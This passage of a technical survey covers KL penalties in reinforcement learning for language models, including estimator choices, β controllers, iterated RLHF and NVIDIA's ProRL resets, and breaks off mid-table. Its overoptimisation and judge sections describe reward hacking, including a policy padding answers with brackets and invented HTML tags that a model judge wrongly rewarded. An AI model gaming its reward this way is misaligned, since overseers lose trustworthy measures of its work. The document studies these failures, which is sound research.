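The correct penalty pushes hardest against C, which the learner generates 26 times as often as the reference. Using k3 in the loss pushes about equally against B and C. Using k3 in the reward makes B more likely, although the learner already generates it 3.5 times as often as the reference.

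These differences also change where training ends up. With a forward-KL penalty, the optimum that Tang and Munos give is

π(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)),

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At β = 0.5 this puts 73% of the probability on C, compared with 26% under the correct penalty. The intended objective J is then 0.11, no better than for the untrained reference, while the true optimum reaches 0.37. Forward KL charges the learner mainly for dropping what the reference writes, so it is lenient about a rare response that becomes common.

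The restraint that k3 provides in the loss is also somewhat accidental, because it comes entirely from the term u − 1, which was included only to reduce noise. Doubling that term would double the strength of the penalty without changing the average value of the estimate.

### Correcting for an older sampling policy

So far the responses have come from the learner. After the first update on a batch, they come from an older policy, which makes even the average value of k3 wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO's penalty omits the weight needed to correct this. The corrected term is w · k3, where w is the ratio of the learner's probability to the sampling policy's.

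Differentiating both factors gives w · k1 · ∇log π(y), so the correction also fixes the direction of the KL. If the token with a reference probability of 0.3 had probability 0.01 when the older policy sampled it and has probability 0.001 now, plain k3 in the loss multiplies ∇log π(y) by 1 − u = −299, while the corrected term multiplies it by −0.57. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's report on that model, adopts this correction and singles out the same case, in which sampled tokens are much less likely under the learner than under the reference.

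Zhang and Ba (2026) separate the two repairs in *EMA Policy Gradient*. Treating the ratio w as a fixed number during differentiation accounts for the older data, but the penalty is still a forward KL, and the multiplier in the example is −29.9. Differentiating through w changes the direction of the KL, even for fresh data, where w equals 1.

Weighting single tokens corrects only part of the mismatch, because the older policy also wrote the text before each token. A full correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens in the response. If each of 1,000 ratios is 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and if each is 0.99, it is 0.00004, so a few responses dominate the batch. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that, apart from the full correction, only a KL penalty combined with the right baseline leaves the optimum π* in place once training reaches it. At the optimum, r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)]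 equals β log Z for every response, so subtracting β log Z gives each response a weight of zero, whichever policy wrote it. However, training has to estimate β log Z for each prompt.

### How much the choice matters in training

Some of these errors may be harmless in practice, because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two policies are close. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and plotted reward against KL. With β = 0.001, putting k3 in the loss and using the correct token-level gradient gave similar curves. Putting k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given KL.

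The choice mattered more when they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL alone. The two policies started far apart. Putting k3 in the loss made little progress, while using the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested task performance more broadly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with k1 or k3, in the reward or in the loss, at β values from 0.05 to 1. They tested the models in-domain on two sets of mathematics problems and out-of-domain on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

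k1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at all of them. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better results than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was as follows.

| Model | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

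In another experiment on the Qwen model, using k3 in both the reward and the loss also worked better than using it in the loss alone. This suggests that the gradient matters more than the estimator.

However, the size of the advantage is hard to interpret because Shah and colleagues compared methods at the same β, and smaller values of β generally worked better. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, using no penalty worked best. Using k3 in the loss might therefore give lower scores partly because it restrains the learner more at a given β. Their measurements of forward KL and entropy did not explain the difference in scores. A comparison at equal KL, like the one by Tang and Munos, would help settle this.

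*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries adopt the corrected k3. That advice needs a qualification for GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If all responses to a prompt are correct, their rewards differ only because of the KL penalty, and the division makes these differences as large as ordinary reward differences, however small β is.

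This may be why k1 in the reward worked for Shah and colleagues, whose main experiments did not divide by the standard deviation, but collapsed with GRPO on all three models tested in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Yao, Wang and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantage from the task reward alone and then subtracting the penalty.

### Sequence-level and token-level penalties

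A token affects the divergence at its own position, but it also changes what the learner writes next. Let dₜ be the log ratio log[π/π_ref] at token t. A sequence-level penalty multiplies ∇log π for token t by

dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + d_T,

whereas a token-level penalty multiplies it by dₜ alone. If a three-token response has log ratios of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, the token-level charges are 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the sequence-level charges are 2.3, 2.2 and 2.0. If the first token tends to lead to the unusual third one, only the sequence-level penalty discourages the learner from starting that way.

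InstructGPT subtracted a KL penalty from the reward at every token, but the penalty was sequence-level in effect because a token's advantage also depends on the penalties in later rewards. GRPO puts its penalty in the loss, where it is token-level.

The sequence-level gradient is the exact gradient of the KL term in J. In the imitation experiment by Tang and Munos, it reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level version. That experiment had no reward, so it did not test whether penalizing tokens for later divergence helps a model learn a task.

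Zhang and Ba argue that it does not help in long reasoning, where the rewards are reliable. A plausible reason is that the penalty on an early token includes thousands of later log ratios, which add noise because that token barely influenced most of them. Reliable rewards also make the penalty less necessary.

Their main evidence comes from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which uses a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, while GRPO reached 31.2%. A token-level penalty whose reference, like WARP's, is an average of the learner's weights reached 34.8%. But WARP as originally published also merges the weights of several separately trained policies, so the gap may have other causes.

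Yao, Wang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion on mathematics. Their method, FRPO, takes each token's GRPO advantage and subtracts β times the sum of the log ratios for that token and later ones. The table gives pass@16, the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, k3 in loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
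| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO is well ahead on the largest model but slightly behind on the middle one, where it trails by 5 to 9 points on the two AIME sets. The comparison also changes two things at once, because k3 in the loss both leaves out later tokens and penalises forward KL. No test has yet kept the direction of KL fixed while adding or removing only the later terms. Until someone runs one, the sequence-level penalty seems to match the stated objective better, but it hasn't been shown to produce better reasoning models.

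### Top-k estimates

A practical advantage of token-level penalties is that software can compute the KL between two next-token distributions exactly, as a sum over the vocabulary. But, as with Divergence PPO, summing over the full vocabulary of typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens takes too much memory, and most of those tokens contribute almost nothing.

Zhang and Ba therefore compute only the most important part exactly. For the usual reverse KL, their top-k estimator works like this at each position:

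1. Take the k most likely tokens under the sampling policy, for instance 32, and add up their exact contributions to the KL.
2. Draw one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary and use its log ratio to estimate the remaining contribution, weighted for how much probability the rest holds.
3. Subtract a correction, Δ, that is zero in value but has a gradient.

The correction Δ is needed because the gradient of a sampled log ratio omits a term that sums to zero only over the full vocabulary. When the vocabulary is split, the remainder is the gradient of the total probability of the top k tokens. Without Δ, minimising the estimate would push probability out of those tokens and into the tail. Adding Δ makes both the value and the gradient correct on average for any k. The estimate is purely sampled when k is zero and equals the exact KL when k is the size of the vocabulary.

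On the search task, with an averaged reference throughout, sampled k3 scored 34.8%, top-k reverse KL 36.4% and top-k forward KL 42.3%. Reverse KL reached a similar score, 42.5%, only when Zhang and Ba kept the push into the tail to maintain entropy. With k = 32, dropping the tail estimate made almost no difference to forward KL.

Since k3 in the loss already has a forward-KL gradient, it is the fair baseline for the top-k method with forward KL. Against that baseline, less noisy estimates brought a large gain, from 34.8% to 42.3%. The results fit less well with the idea that k3's main fault is its direction. Both top-k penalties were token-level, and the reverse KL, which matches the direction in the stated objective, did clearly worse than the forward KL unless it had extra help with entropy.

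### Adjusting β to reach a target KL

Even with a perfect gradient, β still has to be chosen. Ouyang and colleagues tuned it as a constant for InstructGPT and found that human ratings were best at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. The right constant depends on the reward's scale. Setting a target KL instead avoids this problem, because the target is in nats whatever the reward.

Ziegler and colleagues used a simple controller. After each batch it compares the measured KL with the target:

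e = (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e).

With a target of 8 nats and a measured KL of 10, the error is 0.25. The rule limits this to 0.2 and multiplies it by 0.1, so β rises by 2%. This is the largest change allowed per batch, so doubling β takes at least 35 batches. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used the same rule with a multiplier of 0.2 instead of 0.1. The controller uses only the value of the KL, so the problem with k3's gradient doesn't affect it.

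Adjusting β slowly can cause problems if the KL changes quickly. β keeps growing as long as the KL is above the target, even if the KL is already falling. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a PPO run, starting from β = 0.05, in which the policy moved far from the original model and the penalty came to outweigh the reward, which then began to drop midway through training. PPO without KL control reached a higher reward, but at a much higher KL.

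*Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, reduces such overshooting with a controller that adjusts β using the current error, the sum of past errors and how fast the error is changing. The controller is meant to keep the average KL per token between 0.10 and 0.20, and β can range from 0.001 to 100. The paper reports that the KL settles faster and overshoots less than with a rule based on the current error alone, but the controller's settings come from 8-billion-parameter models and need retuning at other sizes.

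## What a fixed reference does when the reward model is imperfect or retrained

The KL penalty keeps the learner near the responses on which the reward model is most reliable, but it doesn't correct errors in the score. It only penalizes distant responses more heavily, and how well this protects against the errors depends on what they look like.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each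 proxy. They used either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation went on, the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy reward generally kept climbing.

With d as the square root of the KL from the initial policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

PPO: d · (a − b log d)

Best-of-n: d · (a − b d).

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a is the rate of improvement near the start and b is how quickly that improvement diminishes. For PPO, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when the KL is 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats. If b is 0.3, it peaks at 3.1 when the KL is 106 nats. In the PPO experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller b and about the same a, so a modest improvement in the reward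 model can allow much more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats of KL. PPO used far more KL for the same gain, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at various strengths, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier on the same curve, much as if the run had been stopped early. At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, widening the gap between them. They warned that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO's clipping, which also slows drift, was on throughout, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

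If the penalty works like early stopping, choosing β amounts to choosing when to stop training. Finding the point where the true reward peaks still requires a measure other than the proxy reward, because the proxy doesn't start to fall there.

Later work found that the PPO formula also fits methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which train directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula predicted win rates judged by GPT-4 with half the error of a quadratic curve. The equivalence with early stopping is less general. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found on a summarisation task that resetting the reference gave gold rewards that no strength of a fixed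 penalty could match. The constraint can therefore change the curve as well as the point where training stops.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They start by explaining why the gain in reward grows with the square root of the KL. If rewards under the reference are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, reweighting by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a KL of σ²/(2β²). The gain is σ√(2·KL), so doubling it takes four times the KL.

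That is the gain when the reward is exact. When everything known about the reward comes from M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues prove that the true gain is at most

σ√(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are usable for the prompt, and the best of n normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean. Once the KL passes roughly log(pM), going further cannot bring any more real reward. Each doubling of the data raises that point by only 0.7 nats.

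The proof assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which isn't true of real rewards, so the experiments matter. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, against 80.3% for √M. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is much better established than the exact formula. They tested best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples from the reference, not trained policies. Since PPO uses KL less efficiently, their limit shouldn't be used directly as a KL limit for PPO.

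### When a small KL gives no protection

Ordinary random errors in the proxy would not make the gold reward fall. Let the proxy reward be r = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. If the two are independent under the reference, exp(r/β) is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), so the optimum π* reweights utility exactly as it would if there were no error. Suppose V and X each have a standard normal distribution under the reference. At β = 0.5, the expected proxy reward is 4, of which 2 is true utility, at a KL of 4 nats. At β = 0.25, it is 8, of which 4 is true utility, at a KL of 16 nats. In this example, half of the gain in proxy reward is error at every β, but a weaker penalty still yields more utility.

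Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then utility under the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially fast.

The result changes when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Kwa and colleagues show by construction that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

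1. Pick a very high score t.
2. Increase the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, where c is a constant, scaling them all by the same factor.
3. Scale down all other responses to make room.

The policy gives probability c/t to responses with reward above t, so they contribute at least (c/t) · t = c to the expected reward. The KL is approximately (c/t) · log[(c/t)/P(r > t)], where P is the probability under the reference policy. As t rises, c/t shrinks faster than the logarithm grows, so the KL goes to zero.

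For example, suppose proxy rewards under the reference policy follow a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed and has a mean of zero. The table gives three policies, each with an expected proxy reward of about 10.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, reference | Probability above t, new policy | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 in a million | 6.7% | 0.67 |
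| 1,000 | 1.1 in a billion | 0.67% | 0.097 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 in a trillion | 0.067% | 0.013 |

With a normal distribution of the same variance, an average score of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 16.7 nats. If the extreme scores come from error, the new policy is no more useful than the reference, because more than 99.9% of the responses in the last row come from the reference's usual output and the rest score highly for reasons unrelated to quality.

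Raising β doesn't help, because at any ordinary β the penalty in the last row is tiny next to a reward of 10. The objective has no maximum, since the proof of the formula for π* relied on the reward having an upper bound, and with heavy tails the normalising sum Z is infinite. Adjusting β to hold the KL at a target doesn't help either, because a limit on KL restricts how much light-tailed utility can improve but not how large heavy-tailed error can get.

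The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the last row, the reference produces a suitable response about once in 900 billion samples, so a learner that trains on its own samples would almost certainly never see one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL would both grow during training.

Kwa and colleagues also checked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for strings that Starling scored as highly as possible. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence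 of 13.35 nats from the Llama model and gain less than 0.03 in reward. The search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings, but it found nothing like the policies in the table.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of utility, the gold reward in Gao's curves should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason it didn't is that the errors are not independent. In one of their examples, utility is normally distributed, but the proxy makes errors only on responses within one standard deviation of average quality. These errors vary more than utility does, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses, and utility stays within one standard deviation of the average however high the score. This can happen without heavy tails. Lowering the KL budget reduces the damage but doesn't make high scores more trustworthy.

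### A model as judge

A bounded reward rules out heavy tails, but a learner can still exploit it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues showed this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In one condition, a program checked the final answer. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge was given the problem and the correct answer, and scored the learner's response from 1 to 5. Both conditions used a version of GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping had no effect.

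One study compared training without regularisation, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation, which uses no reference policy. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the policy gradient from the objective, to steer training away from sharp peaks in the reward. The idea is that similar answers should have similar true rewards, so a sharp peak is probably an error. The method estimates the extra term by computing a second gradient at slightly shifted weights.

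The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, as checked by the program. The trained results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model are averages over three runs.

| | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

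With the judge and no regularisation, the larger model ended far worse than it started. In the smaller model's runs, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early, and the model filled its responses with brackets and invented HTML tags that the judge wrongly rewarded. For the larger model, the KL penalty prevented the collapse and raised accuracy to 55.5%, though the same penalty with the program in place of the judge reached 72.4%. For the smaller model, the penalty gained only 3.5 points over no regularisation, about as much as accuracy varied between runs.

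When the program supplied the reward, the penalty made almost no difference to the larger model's accuracy and lowered the smaller model's by 8 points. Gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy in every column, which suggests that staying near the reference is a rather crude way to avoid reward errors. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that if the judge is wrong over a broad, flat region, gradient regularisation could lead the learner into it. Their theoretical argument also assumes continuous actions and a Gaussian policy, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens.

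### The case for dropping the penalty

The GSM8K results fit the way many developers now train reasoning models. A program that compares the final answer with the correct one is as accurate on an unfamiliar response as on a familiar one, so the main reason to stay near the reference disappears. The penalty still slows learning, and the reference still has to process every response. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed the penalty, as Ackermann and colleagues note, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. According to Dymetman, supporters of removal also argue that the penalty is too conservative for long reasoning. A fixed reference can also eventually halt learning, as the next section discusses.

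Even a correct checker doesn't remove every problem. The program-based reward on GSM8K also included points for formatting, and without regularisation the smaller model focused too much on those. On the MATH dataset, Ackermann and colleagues trained the larger model with a rule-based reward. Without regularisation, its accuracy on the kinds of question it had rarely solved at first rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest questions held steady. With gradient regularisation, its accuracy on the rarely solved kinds reached 16.2%.

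The penalty is also useful when the reward has no errors. When correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, every policy that is always correct earns the same reward, however many different solutions it produces. Dymetman gives an example with five possible responses. The reference gives three correct ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones 0.25 each. Keeping only the correct responses, in the same proportions, gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, at a KL from the reference of 0.69 nats. Always giving the first response earns the same reward at a KL of 2.30 nats. The two policies therefore tie without a penalty, but with any positive β the more varied one scores higher.

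In theory, keeping this variety lowers accuracy very little. The optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β), so at β = 0.1 a reference that is right 1% of the time becomes a policy that is right 99.6% of the time. The smaller model therefore probably scored 8 points lower on GSM8K with the penalty because the penalty was stronger or training stopped short of the optimum.

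A very small β can fail to preserve the variety that it would preserve in theory, because a real model may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates for the five-response example. One is correct 93% of the time and keeps the reference's proportions among correct responses. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same response in 88% of cases. Calculating the objective for both shows that the repetitive policy scores higher once β falls below about 0.064.

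This matters for tasks where a user can try many answers and check them. Models trained with verifiable rewards often beat the model they started from on a single attempt, but their lead shrinks with many attempts and sometimes reverses. FRPO's penalty, described earlier, improved 16-attempt scores over unpenalised GRPO on all three models. Dropping the penalty makes most sense when the checker is reliable and only the first answer counts. The GSM8K results give a strong reason to keep some form of regularisation when using a learned judge.

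### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Iterated RLHF retrains the reward model on fresh comparisons before each round of policy training. If the reference stays fixed, the optimal policy in each round depends only on the latest reward model, so errors in earlier reward models don't affect it.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the final gold reward would be

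d · (a − b log d + b log k).

In the earlier example with a = 1 and b = 0.4, a single round that stops at the peak reaches 1.8. If the same total distance were split across several rounds, two rounds would reach 3.0, three 3.8 and four 4.3. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for a very large number of rounds, because each round then covers only a short distance, where the formula breaks down.

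*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human labellers. Each round collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset, trained a proxy reward model of 70 million parameters, and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Most configurations had eight runs. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so even a KL of 200 nats reduced the reward by only 0.02. The penalty therefore did little to restrain the policy, and the experiment mainly tests the effect of where each round starts.

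The study compared three starting points:

- The original supervised model, which discards everything the policy learned in earlier rounds.
- The last policy, which keeps all of it.
- An interpolation, which averages the weights of the last round's starting policy and its final policy. The KL penalty in these runs measured distance from the new starting point, so the reference moved as well.

Restarting from the supervised model was the most reliable design. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted kept a positive gold reward even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Slight overoptimisation remained under every design.

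When training continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted policies with reward models trained in the same way kept improving. The continued policy's entropy had dropped, so it no longer produced the variety of responses it needed to recover, and the weak penalty did little to pull it back.

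Interpolation's results fell in between. Average gold reward improved in each round, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover, and the method never fully matched restarting. It did better with a 160-million-parameter reward model, perhaps because the policies it averaged were less damaged.

These results don't refute the estimate by Gao and colleagues. Their formula divides one distance into short rounds that each end before much harm is done, whereas these runs took 6,000 steps every time and often went well past the peak. Stopping each round earlier might make it much safer to continue from the last policy, but the study did not test that.

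When every round restarted from the supervised model, training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the latest comparisons did less well, as did training on a mixture of old and new comparisons the same size as a single round's data. The mixture was only slightly better than the latest data alone, so the benefit of pooling seems to come mostly from having more comparisons, up to four times as many by the last round. With pooling, training the reward model therefore takes more compute every round.

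Combining the reward models worked less well than pooling. Averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round, but both require running every reward model on every response.

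## How a reference left behind can stall training

A fixed reference can stall training even when the reward is accurate. As the learner improves, it moves away from the reference, and the penalty can grow until it cancels the reward. A weak penalty avoids this, but training can then stall because the best response becomes so rare that the learner hardly ever learns from it.

### When the penalty cancels the reward

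The gradient of J favours responses whose reward minus β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] is above the learner's average. At the start of training, the learner and the reference are identical, so the log ratio is zero and only the reward matters. The table shows the earlier example with responses A, B and C after the learner has reached the optimum for β = 0.5.

| | Reward | β times log ratio | Reward minus penalty |
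|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | −0.37 | 0.37 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Response C | 2 | 1.63 | 0.37 |

The values in the last column are equal, so the gradient is zero and learning stops at an expected reward of 0.83, although always answering C would earn 2. Stopping there may be wise if the reward comes from a learned model, but if it comes from a reliable checker, the penalty prevents a real improvement.

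Long responses can reach this point through tiny changes in each token's probability. If 5,000 tokens have an average log ratio of 0.02, the response's log ratio is 100. At β = 0.01, the penalty is 1, as much as the full reward for a correct answer.

Lowering β lets the learner move further from the reference before it stops. On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues found that lowering β in stages worked better than keeping it fixed but less well than replacing the reference, which the next section covers.

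### NVIDIA's ProRL experiment

The best-known report of such a stall comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), an NVIDIA project that Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write out long reasoning. They trained it on 40,000 mathematics problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming problems and 10,000 instruction-following prompts. Programs scored all the answers, giving 1 or 0 in mathematics and science and allowing partial credit on the other tasks.

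The team used GRPO with 16 responses per prompt, four updates per batch and a clipping band from 0.8 to 1.4. They added a KL penalty to the loss, using the k3 estimator with β = 0.0001. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, and NVIDIA's later post *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives the length of the run as 2,000 steps.

Validation scores rose during the first run and then became unstable. When the team simply kept training, the score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, fell sharply. In other cases, scores levelled off while the KL from the reference jumped. Liu, Diao and colleagues suggest that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and shrink the policy's updates.

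To remedy this, they used a hard reset, which replaced the reference with a recent copy of the learner and cleared the optimiser's state (the running averages of past gradients that it uses to scale each update). Training then continued, for a total of eight runs.

| Run | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four kinds of task, without instruction following | Scores rose, then became unstable |
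| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated itself |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
| 6 and 7 | 32 responses per prompt, two hard resets | Scores rose again |
| 8 | Limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, back to 16 responses | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

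The final model beat the starting model by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding, 25.1% on science, 18.1% on instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format, which the starting model did not follow.

### Other explanations for the recovery

Run 2 is the clearest evidence because it kept Run 1's settings, and the extension of Run 1 shows what happened without a reset. But the reset cleared the optimiser's state as well as replacing the reference policy, and clearing the state could have restored stability by itself. The team also tended to reset when scores had fallen, so some rebound was likely anyway. It chose when to reset using validation questions drawn from the final benchmarks. The later resets coincided with other changes, such as doubling the number of responses per prompt.

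A sharp fall in the score or a jump in the KL looks more like a policy diverging from its reference than a penalty that has cancelled the reward. When the penalty cancels the reward, both the score and the KL should level off.

The small β is another reason for doubt. In GRPO, the advantage typically multiplies a token's gradient by about 1 or −1. With k3 in the loss, the penalty multiplies it by β(1 − u), where u is the reference's probability for the token divided by the learner's. For a token that has become more likely than it was under the reference, this factor stays below 0.0001 however far training goes. To match an advantage of 1, u would have to reach about 10,000, and by then the learner would have almost stopped producing the token. The KL term can still make up most of the loss, because advantages average zero within a group, so the reward's part of the loss starts each round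 near zero. But the value of the loss is a poor guide to the gradient, which determines how the weights change.

The penalty did have an effect, however. In a separate comparison, Liu, Diao and colleagues found that β = 0.0001 slowed the collapse of entropy relative to no penalty. The reward's gradients also partly cancel across responses, so a small but consistent pull from the penalty may have more influence than its size suggests. ProRL shows that training can recover after a hard reset, but it is weak evidence that the penalty caused the problem.

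ProRL v2 trained for 3,000 steps. According to NVIDIA, it reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL jumped or validation scores stalled, but did not clear the optimiser's state. It scored higher overall than the first version, so clearing the optimiser does not seem essential. But v2 also changed how it computed advantages, added an intermittent length penalty, and switched its KL estimator from k3 to k2, with the log ratio capped at ±10. The cap prevents one rare token from producing an enormous penalty, which may explain some of the stability.

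Even with resets, progress eventually stalled. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training the v2 model after step 3,000, with either 16 or 512 responses per prompt.

| | Extra hours | Mathematics | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 3,000 steps | | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 responses, 225 more steps | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 responses, 535 more steps | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
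| 512 responses, 107 more steps | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 responses, 191 more steps | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

The run with 512 responses was ahead on all three measures after fewer hours, though the gains are only one or two points and the larger batches came with a higher learning rate. Liu, Lu and colleagues explain the gains with an analysis of a single update to a single token. In their analysis, correct tokens that appear in the batch gain probability, but if the sampled rewards are positive on balance, the update lowers the probability of tokens that did not appear, including correct ones. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 but only 0.6% of groups of 512.

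### How the best response can become rarer

More sampling cannot solve the whole problem, because the best response can become rarer even when the algorithm computes the gradient exactly, as if it had sampled every possible response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* and call it coverage collapse. Coverage here is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, so a larger number is worse.

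The simplest case has one prompt and a separate logit for each response. An exact gradient step with learning rate α changes each logit by

α · π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where V is the expected reward. Suppose three responses have probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1, so V is 0.73. The changes in the table are for α = 1, treating the step as very small.

| | Bad | Good | Best |
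|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
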